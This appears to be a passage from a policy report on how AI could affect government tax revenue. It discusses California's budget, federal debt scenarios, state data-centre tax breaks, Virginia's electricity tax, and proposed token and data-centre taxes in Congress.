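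Company profits contributed very little. In January 2026 the State of California raised its income tax forecast by $36.7 billion and its corporation tax forecast by only $1.7 billion, after adjusting for a change in how some business owners pay. Nationally, corporate tax payments have been dropping while profits soar (Faler 2026, *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*). The 2025 tax law gives generous tax breaks for investment, and technology companies are spending enormous sums on chips and data centres. Some of the lost revenue is only delayed, since a company that deducts a chip now cannot deduct it again later.

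California's revenue has grown without more people working. Employers there added only about 7,000 jobs between January and September 2026, and a separate household survey found about 290,000 fewer people in work. Yet income tax withholding in October was 15% above the budget estimate, the Legislative Analyst's Office found. AI may not have caused the weak job market, but a state can lose workers and collect more tax at the same time, so revenue is a poor warning signal of job losses.

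California's tax revenue also held up during the pandemic. Nearly 3 million Californians lost their jobs within weeks in 2020, and the state prepared for a $54 billion budget problem. By November, its analysts were forecasting a $26 billion windfall. Most of the lost jobs had paid less than $20 an hour, while employment of people earning more than $60 an hour had already recovered, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026). As in the factory closures, the workers who lost their jobs had paid little tax. AI could instead threaten the $60-an-hour jobs, though rising share prices might hide the lost tax revenue for a while.

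The boom may not last. In 2025 Californians' capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, reached 8% of personal income. The State of California's *May Revision* notes that this has happened in only three other periods in the past 30 years. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the market looks like a speculative bubble. Without a crash, it expects a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28, growing to about $15 billion a year. If the market crashes in 2027, the shortfall could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). California would then lose revenue because AI had fallen short of investors' expectations rather than because it had replaced too many workers.

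### Would growth make up for lost wages?

Most forecasts expect AI to help the federal budget, though by less than the extra growth alone would suggest. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate that revenue could be up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, higher by 2030 if AI spreads quickly. The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of income. In a separate Brookings analysis, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that a very large rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% to 2% of GDP. They warn that lightly taxed profits, support for displaced workers, higher interest rates, longer retirements and an arms race could offset more than half of this improvement.

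Dynan and colleagues look thirty years ahead. Federal debt is on course to reach 175% of GDP by 2056, and they estimate how much lower it would be under four scenarios if Congress changed nothing:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Reduction in debt by 2056, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion | 0.5 points | 39 points |
| Only the top fifth gain | 0.5 points | 49 points |
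| Only the top fifth gain, and some workers lose their jobs | 0.5 points | 49 points |
| Many workers permanently displaced, and only owners of capital gain | 1.0 points | 49 points |

Inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the top fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 26%, compared with 21% overall. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but reduces debt no further, because the government taxes capital lightly. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* finds that taxing the gains to capital at ordinary rates would bring debt below today's share of GDP. They therefore favour taxing capital income more effectively over a special tax on AI.

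These estimates are probably too optimistic. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that spending would lag behind a faster-growing economy, which it has not done in the past. The fourth scenario also assumes that new investment fully replaces the lost labour and that the profits remain taxable in the United States.

The third scenario most challenges the idea that a budget crisis will make governments protect workers. In it, 2% of workers lose their jobs, and the remaining workers make up for the lost work through longer hours or better skills. GDP, tax revenue and debt are the same as in the second scenario, where nobody loses a job.

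## What have governments done so far about AI and their revenue?

Governments have enacted almost nothing to replace the wage taxes that AI might eliminate. The main new laws in force in late 2026 are American state laws on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. These laws mostly take back part of a tax break that the states had given the industry. Token taxes and plans to spend AI money on displaced workers are still only bills and proposals.

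### Thirty-four options

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, sorts the options for American governments into six groups. The last column gives examples that are already law.

| What the tax would fall on | Options | Who would pay | Examples already law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, cloud providers | Virginia's electricity tax (state), Chicago's tax on cloud computing (local) |
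| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | A 25% tariff on some advanced chips (federal) |
| Data | 3 | AI developers, platforms, data brokers | Small fees, such as California's for data brokers (state) |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and their business customers | Maryland's tax on digital advertising (state), San Francisco's tax on driverless taxi rides (local) |
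| Automation | 4 | Employers | None aimed at AI |
| Businesses and investors generally | 5 | Businesses, investors, heirs | Washington State's capital gains tax (state) |

Few of these laws have much to do with AI. Maryland, San Francisco and Washington State passed theirs before ChatGPT existed. President Trump imposed the chip tariff in January 2026 on national security grounds, and exempted chips for American data centres. The closest thing to an automation tax is unemployment insurance, since American employers who lay off more people usually pay higher contributions, but that applies equally to layoffs caused by a recession.

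### Virginia's bargain

Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world and exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption saved the companies $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. The state Senate voted to end the exemption early, and the dispute left Virginia without a budget at the end of the regular 2026 session.

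In late June, legislators agreed to keep the exemption until 2035 and add a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028 (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would owe about $9.6 million.

The state can keep no more than $600 million a year and has to refund the rest. It reaches that limit at:

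$600 million ÷ $0.011 ≈ 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year

That is the output of about six large nuclear reactors. Once data centres use more than that, further growth in demand from the AI boom will bring the state no extra revenue from the tax.

Even at the limit, the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption costs. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the compromise essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for. Lost revenue was one reason for the new tax, along with public anger about electricity and water use. But the state lost that revenue by exempting servers from tax, not because workers had lost their jobs.

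### Other states cut back

At least 25 states considered bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centres, and eight passed them, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). CBPP, a left-leaning think tank, found that only Maine had repealed all of its breaks. Elsewhere the changes were more limited:

- Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. The governor now wants to end the last exemption, raising another $25 million, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.
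- Arizona froze its exemption until mid-2029. Its governor had wanted to abolish it, according to MultiState, a lobbying and policy firm.
- Ohio's governor stopped taking new applications in May. The exemption had cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*.
- Henrico County, Virginia, raised its yearly tax on data centre computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of value, according to AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*.

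Other states have kept or extended their tax breaks for data centres. Pennsylvania's legislators kept an exemption worth $2 billion (Huangpu 2026, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*). Kentucky created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. The state does tax the power that data centres use, and most of its counties add a 3% tax on energy bills that goes to schools. A tax lawyer quoted in *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy 2026) said that one large data centre could more than double funding per pupil in one of the smallest school districts.

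These states fit the forecast better than the federal government did during the China shock. They were losing large sums, many of their officials knew it, and some acted partly for that reason. CBPP lists lost revenue among the states' motives, along with energy bills and the environment. New York's governor, who halted construction of the largest data centres for a year, cited utility bills and natural resources. At least 14 states do not publish what their tax breaks cost, so officials there may not know how much they are losing.

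However, the states were all responding to a tax break that grew far more expensive than they had planned because the industry was booming, not to a shrinking labour force or falling wages.

### Are the exemptions really subsidies?

*Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper by Jared Walczak for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that a sales tax should fall only on what consumers buy. By that reasoning, servers should be exempt because they are tools for making something else, like machines in a car factory. Forty-six states either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no general sales tax, while most states make data centres meet conditions, such as a minimum investment, before they get the same treatment.

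Sales tax on a data centre can be large. Walczak cites an estimate of $58.3 million in the first year for a data centre with $1 billion of investment and $33 million of annual profit. The estimate for each later year is $9.7 million, mostly because servers need replacing every few years.

He is right that a sales tax should not fall on business equipment, since the tax is passed on in the price of everything the equipment helps to make. But states created these exemptions to attract investment, so they should also be judged by what states get in return. Because 38 states either exempt the equipment or charge no sales tax, much of the advantage to any one state cancels out, as it did when towns bid against each other for factories. Data centres also employ few people once they are built, so a state that waives the sales tax cannot expect much income tax in return.

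Federal tax breaks are much larger. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025, according to figures Ramzanali cites. That is 125 times the yearly limit on Virginia's electricity tax, though some of it is tax postponed to later years.

Payroll tax also favours automation. An employer owes $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary and nothing on $100,000 of AI services, though both are deductible from profits.

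### A token tax that rises with unemployment

US House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026. The bill would tax AI to pay for public jobs, Fortune reported on 1 September. The tax would apply from the start, not only after mass unemployment, and its rate would rise if unemployment rose (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

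Large AI companies would pay whichever of these is higher:

2% × market value of the tokens their models process

3% × their revenue from AI services

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services and also processes tokens for free users and its own products. If all its tokens would be worth $20 billion at market prices, its tax would be $400 million based on tokens or $300 million based on revenue, and it would pay the larger amount. The token calculation makes it harder to avoid the tax by giving AI away or bundling it with other products. Companies that run a freely downloadable model themselves would pay if they use it to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

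The starting rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5%. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs for them.

All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, named after the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give states, towns, schools and nonprofits grants to hire people for work such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

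The program would be small at the starting rates. If each job costs $60,000 a year, 100,000 jobs would cost $6 billion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much only if AI companies sold $200 billion of services. Hiring 1.5 million people, the number of white-collar jobs that Irwin and Brown reported missing, would cost $90 billion a year, or 45% of the same sales.

The tax would also do little to discourage automation. If the AI company passed on the whole 3%, an AI service that replaces a worker paid $100,000 a year for $20,000 would cost $600 more a year.

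### What the trigger measures

A trigger like this would put part of the hopeful forecast into law by making AI companies pay more tax as people lost work, without another vote in Congress. Unemployment pay and disability benefits also rose automatically during the China shock, but here a tax would rise too.

But the trigger follows unemployment, not revenue, and revenue can fall without unemployment rising, for instance when displaced office workers take low-paid jobs. U-4 also misses people who stop working and claim disability benefits, as many British miners did. But U-4 was around 15% in April 2020, so the pandemic would have raised AI companies' tax rate unless the Treasury had used its emergency power to suspend the tax. A trigger tied to income and payroll taxes as a share of GDP would match the forecast better.

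Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defends the bill as a kind of insurance, since it would raise little money if AI turns out not to replace many workers. This is only partly true, because the tax is on sales and AI companies could sell a lot to firms that keep all their staff.

The sponsors gave jobs and fairness as their reasons. Casar objected to billionaires who "get rich by putting you out of work". The sponsors did not mention the income tax the government would lose when they announced the bill.

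Two other Democrats have proposed policies that would take effect only if job losses became large enough, so politicians who disagree about whether mass unemployment is coming can vote for the same law. Senator Brian Schatz planned an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wants an "AI Dividend" that would start paying out once AI displaces workers on a meaningful scale, according to *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans* (Wang, 2026).

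Casar's bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It went to two House committees and gained one more sponsor, also a Democrat, in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* reports that Democrats have won control of both houses. The sponsors could therefore reintroduce the bill and get a hearing, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, but no Republican has sponsored this bill.

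### Other plans in Congress

Democrats and their allies published several more plans in 2026:

| Plan | Who would pay | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, bill, June | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax | A public stake in the companies, dividends, housing |
| Mark Warner, bill, July | Owners of AI data centres, who could no longer deduct equipment at once | No dedicated purpose |
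| Ron Wyden, white paper, August | Data centre operators, through a tax on their revenue and the loss of several tax breaks | Mainly people harmed by AI |
| Elizabeth Warren, proposal | AI companies, based partly on their data centres' energy use | Workers |

The Wyden plan is the most detailed. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests taxing data centre sales at a rate in the low single digits. If a large company uses its own data centre and so has no sales to tax, the government would estimate the value of the service from its costs. The plan also covers data centres in space. It says the country "will need new streams of revenue", and the money is meant to pay for higher energy prices, strained resources and upheaval at work. The staff did not present the tax as a replacement for lost wage taxes.

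Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation object that a small tax on revenue can be a large tax on profit. A 4% tax on revenue takes 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, and twice the profit of a company with a 2% margin. Their 2026 paper, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Nearly all of that would come by 2032, and from 2034 the government would collect less than it would without the bill. Ending an early deduction mostly brings tax payments forward, so it would do little to replace a permanent loss of wage taxes.

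None of the plans with support from both parties would impose a tax. One Senate bill would improve tracking of layoffs caused by AI, and a House bill would give companies a credit of up to $2,500 per employee for AI training. The Senate bill might matter more than it seems, because officials learned how much damage the China shock had done only after the jobs were gone.

Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes were for. ITEP, a left-leaning research group, identifies three aims behind the plans: sharing the gains more fairly, making companies pay for specific harms, and giving the public a stake in AI. ITEP does not list replacing lost revenue as a separate aim.

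### Can a government tax a token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that a tax on AI tokens would work. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, he said that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base, and that it is hard to establish what counts as one token. Tokens also differ in quality, since one from a leading model may do far more work than one from a cheap model.

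Casar's bill partly avoids these problems by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. The invoice shows the price of tokens that customers buy, but the tax office would have to estimate a price for tokens that a company uses itself. Location is a harder problem because, as 宋 (Song) points out in *向AI征税？*, a commentary from a Chinese brokerage, a company could produce tokens in a country with no token tax and sell them to users in a country that has one. Governments would need to coordinate, as they did on the global minimum tax, or tax the customer instead of the producer.

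Critics also question the need for new taxes. ITIF doubts that wages will shrink enough as a share of income to justify them, and the Tax Foundation economists expect existing taxes on profits, capital gains and wages to capture much of the gain from AI. That expectation is plausible if AI raises most people's incomes, but less convincing if the gains go mainly to capital, which the federal government taxes lightly.

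AI companies have raised some of these ideas themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that the government take perhaps 3% of AI revenue and redistribute it. According to Song, OpenAI has discussed making firms that replace workers with AI pay some of the tax those workers used to pay. Neither company told Fortune whether it supports the bills now in Congress.

### Who worries about the revenue?

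People outside government have argued most directly for taxing AI to replace lost revenue. In August, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots, partly because the federal government would need another source of money if fewer people paid income tax.

The International Monetary Fund took up the subject at its annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. A panel discussed whether to tax computing power, energy or AI subscriptions, according to Bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026). One concern was that a tax which slows the replacement of workers would also delay gains in productivity and pay. Adrian Brown, who runs the Windfall Trust, presented estimates for rich countries in which AI displaces about 30% of workers over ten years:

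| What the estimate includes | Cost as a share of government revenue |
|---|---|
| Lost taxes only | 3–4% |
| Also profits moving abroad | about 8% |
| Also extra welfare spending | 10% or more |

Brown urged every government to start testing whether its finances could cope. The panel made no law. These figures depend on an assumption about job losses that may be far too high, but they imply a possible revenue loss well above the 2.4% of federal receipts that the China shock cost.

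Proposals elsewhere are at an early stage. A British think tank called for a token tax in August 2026. South Korea has discussed a citizens' dividend, which Song describes as a way to share public income or returns on capital with everyone. A dividend would help people whose wages fall, but it would cost the treasury money, so its purpose cannot be to protect revenue.
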